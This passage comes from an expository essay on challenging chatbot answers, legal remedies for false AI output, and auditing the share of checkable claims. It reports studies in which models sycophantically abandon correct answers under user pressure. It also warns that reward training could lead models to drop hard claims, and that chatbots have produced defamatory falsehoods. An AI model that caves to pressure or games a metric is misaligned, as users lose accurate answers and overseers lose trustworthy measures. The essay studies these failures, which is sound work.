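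Now suppose the chatbot still revises 60% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. It makes 16 revisions, 12 of them corrections of wrong answers, and the user finishes with 88 right answers. The chatbot corrects no more mistakes than before, but a revision is now evidence that the original answer was wrong. If it changed every answer when challenged, or none of them, its response to a challenge wouldn't help her distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

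Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for when challenging improves accuracy. If c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k is the share of right answers that it abandons, a challenge helps when the share of answers that were right to begin with is below:

c / (c + k)

In the first version of the example, the break-even accuracy is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 60%. Challenging every answer did harm because 80% of them were right. But a user who can tell which answers are doubtful might challenge only 20, of which 10 are right. She then gains 6 right answers and loses 4, which leaves her with 12 right instead of 10. Even a chatbot that gives way easily can be worth challenging when the user has a good reason for doubt.

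### Can current models tell a good objection from a bad one?

Lee measured both rates in four small open models on multiple-choice questions, using the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models sometimes had room for only a short reply before giving their final answer, and sometimes for a much longer one.

| Model, test and longest reply allowed | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
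|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge, 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge, 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge, 96 tokens | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge, 1,024 tokens | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, science, 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

With room to reason, both Qwen models corrected far more of their mistakes, and challenging them improved accuracy. OLMo's small loss in accuracy could be due to chance, but it fits the rule, because the model was right 76.6% of the time, above its break-even point of 74.2%. So a user should probably ask a chatbot to work through the question again rather than give a quick yes or no.

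These models chose from four options, one of which was always right. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked models to answer questions in their own words and found that an objection with no content led them to abandon some right answers and correct almost no wrong ones. One model had 81 errors that persisted when the question was asked again. Repeating the question over several more turns corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording.

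The models also adopted many plausible wrong answers that the user supplied, so a user who doesn't already know the right answer may just get her guess back. Evidence worked better only if it was relevant. A sentence retrieved from a document repaired 67% to 76% of persistent errors when it contained the answer, and at most 12% when it didn't. Irrelevant sentences also led the models to abandon up to 70% of their right answers.

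Lee and Tran studied fairly small models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on moral questions with no agreed right answer. They ran about 760,000 short exchanges, with and without a user objection, to subtract the changes a model would have made anyway. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without an objection. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without stating an opinion, the increase was only 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 13 and 22 points respectively. A ranking of models by sycophancy therefore depends heavily on how the test phrases its objections.

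Huang and Zhang found that two models changed their answers to arithmetic problems for very different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly redid the calculation. It showed written working in 15% of its replies when there was no objection, and in 70% to 91% under most of the civil objections. About 85% to 94% of those recalculations ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

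The user can see whether the reply contains a new calculation. If it does, she can follow it and look for the step that changed. If the chatbot only agrees with her and gives a new number, she has little reason to prefer it to the old one. But written working can also mislead. When the researchers put a derivation with one corrupted step into the conversation, Sonnet defended the wrong result more than it defended the same result without working. It still corrected the bad derivation in 57% and 38% of replies to two objections, while it abandoned a sound one in 6% and 4%. This separates wrong from right far better than the 60% and 40% in the first version of the invented example, though the result comes from a small set of problems.

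Training models to resist pressure isn't a good solution. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that such training, tried on four small models, often made them worse at learning from evidence too. In one fact-checking test, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned its right answers 33 percentage points less often after the training, but it also corrected its wrong answers about 50 points less often when given a passage with the right information.

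Before any such training, the models learned more from a passage when the user presented it as a reference note than when the user presented the same words as an opinion. A user with a leaflet would therefore do better to quote and name it than to present its contents as an opinion. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct (2026)* found a related weakness when the disagreement came from other language models. Their unanimous wrong answers did more harm than their unanimous right answers did good, so pasting in a second model's answer can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

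### Attacking one step of an argument

A user who writes "that's wrong" doesn't specify which part of the chatbot's answer she doubts. Some researchers have built systems that lay out an argument so that she can challenge a particular step. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2025), Freedman, Dejl and colleagues have a language model write reasons for and against a claim and score each from 0 to 1. A fixed formula, rather than the model, then determines whether the claim is accepted.

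Suppose a traveller asks whether an airline owes her compensation (the scores are invented). The claim starts at 0.5. The system offers one reason for it, "your flight arrived four hours late", with a score of 0.8, and one reason against it, "bad weather may have caused the delay", with a score of 0.3. Since the reason in favour is stronger, the formula moves the claim towards 1:

0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75

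The traveller looks at her records and sees that the flight was only two hours late. She adds this as an objection to the first reason, with a score of 0.9. The objection weakens that reason, and the reason against is now the stronger of the two, so the claim moves towards 0:

Reason in favour = 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08

Claim = 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.08) = 0.39

The claim's score falls below 0.5, so the system rejects it. The user can see exactly why, and she could not have got the same result by complaining or repeating herself. The reasons shown are the ones that determined the verdict, whereas an ordinary chatbot can write a plausible explanation for a conclusion it reached some other way.

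The formula can't check whether the flight was two hours late, so if the traveller enters a false objection with a high score, the claim falls just as it would for a true one. Someone still has to judge each objection, but in this case they judge one sentence about an arrival time instead of a whole answer.

### Asking the company to correct it

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) treats the ability to object as something designers have to build in from the start. It recommends five features:

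- safeguards against harmful behaviour;
- controls that let people intervene in a decision;
- explanations of what the system did;
- a way to request review by a human;
- tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system.

It pairs these with practices for developers, such as monitoring the system after release and accepting outside oversight. Karnatak and colleagues draw on this work in requiring that users be able to correct or override an answer.

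The framework fits a benefits office better than a chatbot. If a system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, an official can reopen the file and change the decision. A chatbot company may have no single record to change. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, found this out when ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for him. Fortune (2024) reports that he asked OpenAI to stop this and, according to his later complaint, was told it was impossible. OpenAI said it could not change information already in the system but could block its use on certain prompts, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children*.

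Whether a correction reaches later users depends on where someone makes it.

| Where the correction goes | Who benefits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The user who made it, while the model can still read it | Everyone else gets the old answer |
| A filter on certain prompts or names | Users whose prompts trigger it | Other wordings may escape it, and it may block true information too |
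| A page that the system retrieves | Users whose question makes the system find that page | The model may answer without searching |
| The model's parameters | Everyone who uses the retrained model | Retraining is slow, and the mistake may survive it |

The man in Engadget's headline is Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and was serving 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). The story was false, but it included his real home town and the right number of children. ChatGPT stopped identifying him as a murderer after it gained web search. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that noyb, the privacy organisation Schrems founded, says the false information is still in the system.

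It isn't clear what "in the system" means here. The model's parameters may make a story about the murders a likely continuation of his name, even if the model never stored a sentence about them. In that case, web search gives the model better text to work from, but the old answer could return whenever it replies without searching. In tests by Amani and colleagues, one of OpenAI's models answered most prompts without searching, though a question about a named person may well trigger a search more often.

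In 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial commissioners found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws, partly because ChatGPT's users had no way to access, correct or delete the personal data behind it. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that the company agreed to explain within six months how users can challenge the accuracy of its answers. That should help people object, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to correcting anything.

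### Rights to correction, review and explanation

Three rights in European law might seem to cover a wrong AI answer. Two are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and one is in the AI Act.

| Provision | What a person can demand | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 16 | Correction of inaccurate data | Personal data about the person who asks | 25 May 2018 |
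| GDPR, Article 22 | Not to be subject to certain automated decisions or, where the law allows them by contract or consent, human review and a chance to contest them | Decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Decisions with such effects that an organisation bases on a listed high-risk system, if the person thinks they harm their health, safety or fundamental rights | 2 August 2026 |

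Article 86 of the EU AI Act may have little effect for now, because amendments have postponed the main duties for the high-risk systems it covers to 2 December 2027. It also entitles people only to an explanation of a decision, not to have the decision changed.

Most chatbot answers fall outside Articles 16, 22 and 86. When a chatbot gives a man the wrong dose for his toothache, Article 16 doesn't apply because the dose isn't personal data about him. Articles 22 and 86 don't apply because nobody has made a decision about him; he decides for himself whether to take the tablets. The same goes for a woman who asks a chatbot whether a bank would lend her money. But if the bank's software refuses her application with no human involved, she can contest the refusal.

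Organisations can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve the result. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. An employer who follows a chatbot's ranking of job applicants could face the same argument.

Hjalmar Holmen has a better case than the man with toothache because the answer was about him. noyb (2025) filed his complaint with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, relying on the GDPR's principle that personal data must be accurate. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model. One legal difficulty is whether an invented story counts as personal data. According to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, that depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional.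 ChatGPT's story is hard to treat as fiction because it contains real details.

Neither of noyb's complaints about false ChatGPT output has led to a decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took the lead on Hjalmar Holmen's in June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026. noyb filed the older complaint, Schrems's, in Austria on 29 April 2024, and the Austrian authority concluded that September that it was not solely responsible for the case. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit in Ireland in January 2025. It was still pending in October 2026, according to the case list in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*.

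Even if a complaint succeeds, the correction might not reach the people who saw the false answer. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A chatbot company could in principle search its logs for every user who received the murder story, but it would probably argue that this is disproportionate.

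### Suing over an answer

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. In an early American case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist an answer falsely stating that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, reasoning that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, since ChatGPT had displayed warnings and he soon established that the story was false. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

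The journalist's check therefore protected OpenAI as well as Walters. When people believe a false answer and act on it, they do more harm to its subject, who then has a stronger legal claim. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company claims that customers cancelled contracts as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year over false statements from its chatbot, and Meta settled within months.

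The Georgia court gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings, but one of noyb's lawyers argues that a tiny disclaimer "clearly isn't enough". A Hamburg court was less forgiving than the Georgia court and, in a preliminary ruling in September 2025, ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact is funded. Unlike damages, an order like this can protect later users, if the company finds a way to comply.

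Defamation law helps the person an AI answer is about rather than the user who relied on it, but one user won a small case against Air Canada in 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and claim the bereavement discount later. Air Canada refused to pay, pointing out that the chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy. A tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars because it saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not.

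## Is the share of answers that can be checked a usable indicator?

Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a wrong answer and linked to the page with the correct information. An auditor would count that answer as checkable if it only needed a link, but not if the link had to support it.

The checkable share is the proportion of answers, or of claims within answers, that meet a stated standard for checkability. It is an appealing indicator because a regulator or buyer could compare companies by one percentage, but that percentage depends heavily on the standard.

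### One chatbot, many percentages

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 claims from one chatbot's answers (all the figures are invented).

| Standard | Claims that meet it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim carries a link | 900 | 90% |
| The link opens | 855 | 85.5% |
| The linked page supports the claim | 760 | 76% |
| A second, independent source covers the claim | 500 | 50% |
| A typical user can check the claim in five minutes | 300 | 30% |
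| A user did check the claim | 40 | 4% |

The company could truthfully advertise 90% while a critic truthfully reported 30%. The bottom row doesn't belong in the checkable share because it measures what users actually do rather than what they could do. It still largely determines how useful the share is.

A less obvious fault of the 76% is that it leaves out claims that the linked page contradicts. For catching mistakes, such a page is as useful as one that supports the claim. Moffatt's answer would count as uncheckable because the linked page contradicted it, even though that page was what he needed to see the mistake. Suppose that 30 of the 95 pages that open but don't support their claims contradict them. Readers could then settle 790 claims, or 79%, from the linked pages. In the audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues, the cited pages clearly supported 84.6% of claims and contradicted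 2.7%, so readers could settle about 87%.

That audit also shows that, for a real product, the figure depends on the standard used. Every overview had at least one link, so 100% were checkable by the loosest standard, but the cited pages supported only 89% of the claims, even counting vague support.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, gives separate rates, rather than a single figure, for claims that outside evidence verifies, claims that nobody can verify that way, and claims that are missing from the cited source. This is sensible because a claim missing from its cited source may still be easy to verify elsewhere.

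### What to count

Suppose the 1,000 claims came from 100 answers with ten claims each. If the 240 claims without support are spread evenly, every answer has at least two of them, and the share of fully supported answers is 0%. If they all fall in 24 answers, that share is 76%. Someone who acts on a whole answer needs to know the share of fully supported answers, while an engineer looking for faults needs the share of supported claims. An auditor can easily publish both.

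The auditor also has to decide what counts as a claim. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news answers, keeps only claims that stand alone, are specific enough to verify, make a single assertion and match what the answer meant. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) excludes subjective claims, and hypothetical ones with no explicit condition. It would keep "if rents rise, fewer people will move here", and also "this option is more viable" if the context is something that can be assessed, such as cost.

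Such filters matter most for advice. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims are advice that no source settles, such as "you'd be happier in the Leeds job", and none of these is among the 760 supported claims. If the auditor leaves them out, the supported share rises from 76% to 95%. This hides how much of the chatbot's output is opinion, but counting the advice as failures would penalise the chatbot for answering questions that have no factual answer. It would be clearer to report that pages support 76% of the claims, 4% lack support, and no source could settle the other 20%. Advice also often rests on facts that can be checked, such as "rents are lower in Leeds".

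An average also treats a claim about a film star and a claim about a dose as equals. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 claims are about doses, and that a typical user can check 5 of those in five minutes, along with 295 of the other 950. The overall share is 30%. If the auditor gives each dose claim a weight of 100, the share becomes:

(5 × 100 + 295) / (50 × 100 + 950) ≈ 13%

With a weight of 10, the share is 24%. No weight is obviously correct, so it seems better to publish two figures, 10% for doses and 31% for everything else. This also fits Karnatak and colleagues' view that strength in one area shouldn't compensate for a serious failure in another.

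Results can also differ by language. In an audit of six commercial chatbots, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that English Wikipedia was the most cited site for questions in Hindi, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. The chatbots gave little or no sign that they had used a substitute source. A link to English Wikipedia passes most of the standards in the table, but a reader who doesn't know English can't use it.

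### Does a more checkable system leave fewer mistakes?

An answer that can be checked may still be false. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test that uses AI-written misinformation, rates the checkability of an article from 1 for pure opinion to 5 for text full of separately falsifiable claims, so an article can score 5 even if every claim in it is false.

The question for safety is how many mistakes remain after users have done whatever checking they do. Compare two invented systems. System A is right 95% of the time, and users can check 40% of its answers. System B is right 80% of the time, and users can check 90%. Assume that every check catches an error if there is one, and that wrong answers are as checkable as right ones. If users check a share u of the answers they can check, the undetected errors per 100 answers are:

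A: 5 × (1 − 0.4u) = 5 − 2u

B: 20 × (1 − 0.9u) = 20 − 18u

B leaves fewer undetected errors when 20 − 18u is less than 5 − 2u. Rearranging gives 16u > 15, so u has to be above 0.9375, or about 94%.

| Share of checkable answers that users check | Undetected errors with A | Undetected errors with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 13% | 4.7 | 17.7 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| 93.75% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
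| 100% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The 13% row matches the invented audit if all 40 claims that users checked were among the 300 they could check in five minutes. At that rate, someone who picked B for its higher checkable share would be left with nearly four times as many errors as someone who picked A. B's users would have to make 75 checks per 100 answers to get down to the five errors that A's users have without checking.

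Relaxing the assumptions mostly makes B look worse. If users catch only 90% of the errors in the answers they check, A leaves 3.2 errors and B leaves 3.8, even when users check everything they can. B's wrong answers may also be harder to check than its right ones. If users can check fewer than 85% of B's errors, more than three always remain, and B can't match A.

B does benefit if users have a good sense of which answers look doubtful. The 94% is the share of checkable wrong answers that users have to check, so these users could reach it while leaving many right answers unchecked. Fluent prose makes doubtful answers hard to spot, but highlighting doubtful passages might help.

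The checkable share is still a useful indicator, as long as systems are also compared on accuracy. If two systems are both right 95% of the time, the more checkable one is better. When users check half of the checkable answers, a checkable share of 40% leaves 4 undetected errors per 100 answers, while a share of 90% leaves 2.75.

A defender of the indicator can ask how anyone knows that A is right 95% of the time. If auditors could check only the 40 answers in 100 that users can check, they would find 38 right and 2 wrong and know nothing about the other 60, so A's accuracy could be anywhere from 38% to 98%. For B, they would check 90 answers and find 72 right, so its accuracy would be between 72% and 82%. On that evidence, B might be the more reasonable choice.

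I think this is the best argument for caring about checkability, though it concerns the share of answers that expert auditors can check, rather than the share that users can. An auditor with a week and a pharmacist to consult can check many answers that a user with five minutes can't. If expert auditors can settle nearly all of A's answers, they can establish its 95% figure and users can rely on that record, but if they can settle only 40%, that figure is mostly a guess.

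Neither share measures what an answer leaves out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions, cites an audit in which the vast majority of overviews about baby care and pregnancy omitted basic medical safeguards. A reader could find support for every sentence of such an overview and never learn about the missing warning.

### Sampling error

An auditor who finds support for 760 of 1,000 claims has an estimate of 76%, and a different sample would give a somewhat different figure. If the claims were independent, the 95% margin of error would be:

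1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000) ≈ 2.6 percentage points

But claims in the same answer tend to fail together, for instance when the system fetched the wrong page. Suppose the correlation between claims in an answer is 0.3 (an invented figure) and each answer has ten claims. By the formula used earlier for the ten AI judges, the sample is then equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 270, independent claims, and the margin of error is about 5 points.

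So an auditor gains more by collecting more answers than by extracting more claims from each one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which examines AI reviews of scientific papers, handles this problem by resampling whole papers. It draws 82 papers at random from its set of 82, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

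Margins of error are much wider for the claims that matter most, because there are fewer of them. If users can quickly check 5 of 50 dose claims, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. An auditor should therefore collect extra questions about doses instead of relying on a general sample.

### When the links change between runs

The same question can produce different links each time, so one answer is only a sample. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent 200 questions on each of three consumer topics to three AI search products on nine consecutive days. For each pair of answers to the same question, he divided the number of websites cited in both by the number cited in at least one. If two answers cite four sites each and have two in common, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

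| Product | Median overlap | Pairs that cited exactly the same sites |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.1% or less |
| SearchGPT | 0.33 to 0.40 | 5% to 8% |
| Perplexity | 0.50 | 3% to 5% |

He also repeated the questions about running gear every ten minutes for about four hours. The mix of cited sites still shifted, although few web pages would have changed in that time. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) submitted 10,000 questions to Reddit's AI search tool three times each. Most of the difference between runs came from which posts the tool retrieved, not from how it wrote them up.

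Over longer periods, the links change more. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared links collected about two months apart and found an overlap of 45% for ordinary search results and 18% for AI Overviews, although the topics covered stayed much the same. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked which pages within a website three AI products cited over 90 days. For Gemini, two periods ten weeks apart shared 29% of the variation in which pages were cited, compared with 14% for ChatGPT and 0% for Perplexity. Perplexity was the steadiest product in Sielinski's tests and the least steady here. These two studies measured different things, but a product could also be consistent from hour to hour and still change over months.

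How much the references change also depends on the question. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026), a second round of reports kept 21 of the 22 first-round references for one question and 13 of 38 for another.

A chatbot could cite different pages each time it is asked and still have support for 76% of its claims. Sielinski measured which sites appeared, not whether they supported the claims, so the checkable share may be steadier than the list of links. An auditor can test this by repeating some of the questions. *Ask Again* (2026) notes that some researchers recommend seven or eight runs to establish whether a source appears, and itself uses 50 to study which items an answer lists and in what order. The auditor also needs to save the cited pages at the time, because the text behind a link may change.

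Because the links change, a user whose friend checked an answer yesterday can't assume that today's answer to the same question has the same sources or makes the same claims.

### Correcting an automated judge

Most auditors have a language model judge whether each page supports its claim, and assessing more claims doesn't remove the judge's mistakes.

If the auditor knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, she can correct its figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of supported claims that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of unsupported claims that it rejects:

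true share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and accepts 84% of a chatbot's claims (the 84% is invented). The corrected share is:

(0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.6 = 90%

The judge's figure was too low because it wrongly rejected a tenth of the many good claims. If the same judge accepts 60% of another chatbot's claims, the corrected share is 50%. This figure is too high because the judge wrongly accepted three tenths of the many bad claims. An imperfect judge makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are. The real gap between these two chatbots is 40 points, but the judge's figures differ by only 24.

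The auditor learns the judge's error rates by having people label a sample of claims. If they label 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, and the judge then assesses 1,000 new ones, the interval Lee and colleagues recommend for the 90% figure runs from about 81% to 100%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so having the judge assess another 10,000 claims would barely narrow the interval.

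The labelled sample also needs enough unsupported claims. NewsBench calibrated its judge on about 200 labelled claims, and supported claims substantially outnumber unsupported ones in its full data. If 89% of the claims in a random sample of 200 were supported, only about 22 would be available for estimating the judge's specificity, the share of unsupported claims it correctly identifies. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten claims of each kind to estimate the judge's error rates, then using those estimates to choose how many more of each kind to label.

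The correction fails when the judge is barely better than chance. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-point error in the judge's figure becomes a ten-point error in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another method, PPI++, which starts with the share of labelled claims that people found supported. It then adjusts that share by part of the difference between the judge's rate on the new claims and its rate on the labelled ones.

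The Rogan–Gladen formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration sample as in the full data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used the formula with a judge that recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs of review comments and 91 of 94 non-matching ones, which meant assuming that those rates held for 65,704 pairs. A judge calibrated on film trivia may do much worse on drug trials, so an auditor who reports medical claims separately should calibrate the judge on medical claims too.

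### Raising the figure without improving the checks

Once a percentage affects sales or regulation, companies have a reason to raise it. In the invented audit, the chatbot's maker could do so in several ways without helping anyone catch a mistake:

- Add links. A link on each of the 100 bare claims raises the share that carry a link from 90% to 100%, wherever the links lead.
- Drop hard claims. If the chatbot no longer makes the 240 unsupported claims, the share with support rises from 76% to 100%. One of the lost claims might have been a true warning about liver disease.
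- Pad answers with easy facts. Another 1,000 claims like "Leeds is a city in England", all with good links, raise the share to 1,760 of 2,000, or 88%.
- Turn facts into opinions. "Eight tablets is safe" is a claim, but "many people feel comfortable with eight" may drop out of the count.
- Choose agreeable pages. The system can write the claim first and then search for a page that matches it, ignoring any that disagree.
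- Supply the second source. A company that publishes pages written by its own model can create agreement that looks independent.

If engineers train a model with rewards for supported claims, it may well learn to make fewer difficult claims, because that is easier than finding better evidence. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "legitimacy laundering" for cases where retrieved documents lend authority to a conclusion that the cited passages don't justify. A target for how many answers include links could encourage this. Kasneci and Kasneci want systems to display the exact supporting passage, separate evidence from inference, date the retrieved material and show conflicting sources. A company would find it harder to meet those requirements with links that don't support the answer,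 though it could still choose a misleading passage.

An auditor can block some of these methods. If a pharmacist lists in advance the points a good answer about each drug must contain, a dropped warning counts as a failure instead of disappearing from the total. Padding also becomes pointless, because the extra facts aren't on the list. The auditor should choose the questions, keep them secret, and publish the number of claims per answer and the refusal rate alongside the share. Pages picked because they agree with the answer and planted second sources are harder to deal with, since someone has to search for the evidence the system left out.

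### What other measures would add

Seeded-error detection directly tests how well people check answers. Researchers plant known mistakes in a set of answers and count how many of the mistakes people find. If people find 3 of 10, the detection rate is 30%, regardless of how the answers' links look.

Software developers already test automated checkers on false values as well as real ones. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a program that tries to trace the numbers in papers by AI research agents back to the agents' own records. Its coverage, the share of real claims it certifies, is similar to the share of answers that can be checked. A program could reach 100% coverage by certifying everything, so the researchers also shift real values to make false ones and measure how many of these the program accepts. The share of answers that can be checked needs a similar second measure, of how many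 planted false answers people accept.

In tests that use planted errors, people who know they are being tested probably check more than they do at home. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, which a model produces because they are plausible. Planting a false dose in a real patient's answer would be unethical, so these tests have to take place in studies where participants are told about the errors before they leave.

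Time to verify is a measure of the effort a check takes. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used several tools to fact-check data-driven articles. Sessions averaged 24.3 minutes and produced 6.0 verdicts, or roughly one every four minutes, including the time people spent reading and choosing claims. For 11.3% of their verdicts, they gave up and marked the claim unverifiable. A five-minute standard therefore looks realistic for an article of this kind, but it is so close to the average that many claims would fail it. Speed is also a poor measure of quality, because the quickest way to check an answer is to glance at a link and believe it. Researchers should measure how long people take to reach a correct verdict.

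A correction rate measures what happens after someone finds a mistake, so it can be high even when few mistakes are reported. If users meet 1,000 wrong answers, report 10 and see 9 of them fixed, the company can claim a rate of 90% although it corrected only 0.9% of the errors. A better measure would take mistakes that auditors have confirmed and count how many no longer appear when someone else asks the same question a month later.

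The reliance certificate that Vardi and Sedoc published in September 2026 is most useful for advice that no source settles, where the checkable share is least useful. It tests a model's choice between two options in four tiers, by repeating the question, rephrasing it, narrowing its context and widening its context. In the main study, each model answered the identical question ten more times, and later answered eight narrower versions and eight questions about broader or related cases. A single reversal in either of the first two tiers means "no warrant", and only a recommendation that passes all four tiers gets "strong warrant". Of 100 test recommendations from GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 got no warrant and 36 got strong warrant, while 81 of the 100 from a small Llama model got no warrant.

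The certificate can reveal weakness that a model's stated confidence does not show. Two models reported 100% confidence when choosing between selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue and 750 for a 1,000-seat one, yet both failed at the first two tiers. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence in its choice between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, yet it passed every test. On 40 further questions that experts had graded in advance, the certificates matched the experts' grade exactly in 30% to 60% of cases, depending on the model.

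Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that having too few test questions can make a recommendation look better supported than it is, but never less. They also don't intend the certificate as a rule for action, since a grade good enough for a low-stakes, reversible decision may be too weak for one that is hard to undo.

| Measure | What it adds to the checkable share | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded-error detection | Whether people catch mistakes | Planted errors may be too easy, and people may try harder than usual |
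| Time to verify | What a check costs the user | A careless check is quick |
| Correction rate | Whether finding a mistake helps the next user | Few reports can make it look high |
| Reliance certificate | How stable a piece of advice is | A consistent mistake gets the top grade |

### Four figures instead of one

A buyer or regulator could learn most of what matters from four figures, each reported separately for high-stakes questions:

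1. The error rate, from experts who assess a random sample of answers and count missing warnings as errors.
2. The checkable share by a demanding standard, meaning the proportion of claims that a typical user can settle correctly, as true or false, within five minutes and without asking the same system.
3. The share of planted errors that users catch when nobody has told them to check.
4. The share of confirmed errors that are gone a month later, when auditors repeat the question about eight times in fresh conversations.

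When no source can settle whether advice is right, a reliance certificate could replace the share of answers that can be checked, as long as readers understand that the certificate measures consistency.

The error rate and the catch rate come closest to what people care about. If a system makes 5 errors per 100 answers and users catch 20% of them, 4 get through. The checkable share mainly helps explain the catch rate. If users catch few errors, better sources might help when the share is low, but when it is high, users probably aren't checking and more links won't help.

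Researchers could test whether increasing the share of checkable claims helps people catch more errors. They would give two groups the same answers with the same planted errors, but make 40% of the claims checkable for one group and 90% for the other. If people check half of what they can and catch every error they check, the groups should catch 20% and 45% of the errors. About 55 planted errors per group, each shown to a different person, would be enough to detect a difference that large about four times in five. If both groups caught about 20%, the higher share would not have helped those users catch more errors, and regulators should stop treating it as a sign of safety.

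The result would depend on how much people check. If they check only 4% of what they can, the expected catch rates are 1.6% and 3.6%, and telling those apart as reliably would take about 1,000 people in each group. A difference that small would also be a poor reason to choose one system over another.

The other three figures also need to be tested. Researchers could follow people who use different systems for real decisions, such as whether to claim a benefit or see a doctor, and have experts judge those decisions. If people using the systems with better figures made just as many harmful mistakes, the whole set of figures would have failed the test, even if auditors had measured them carefully.
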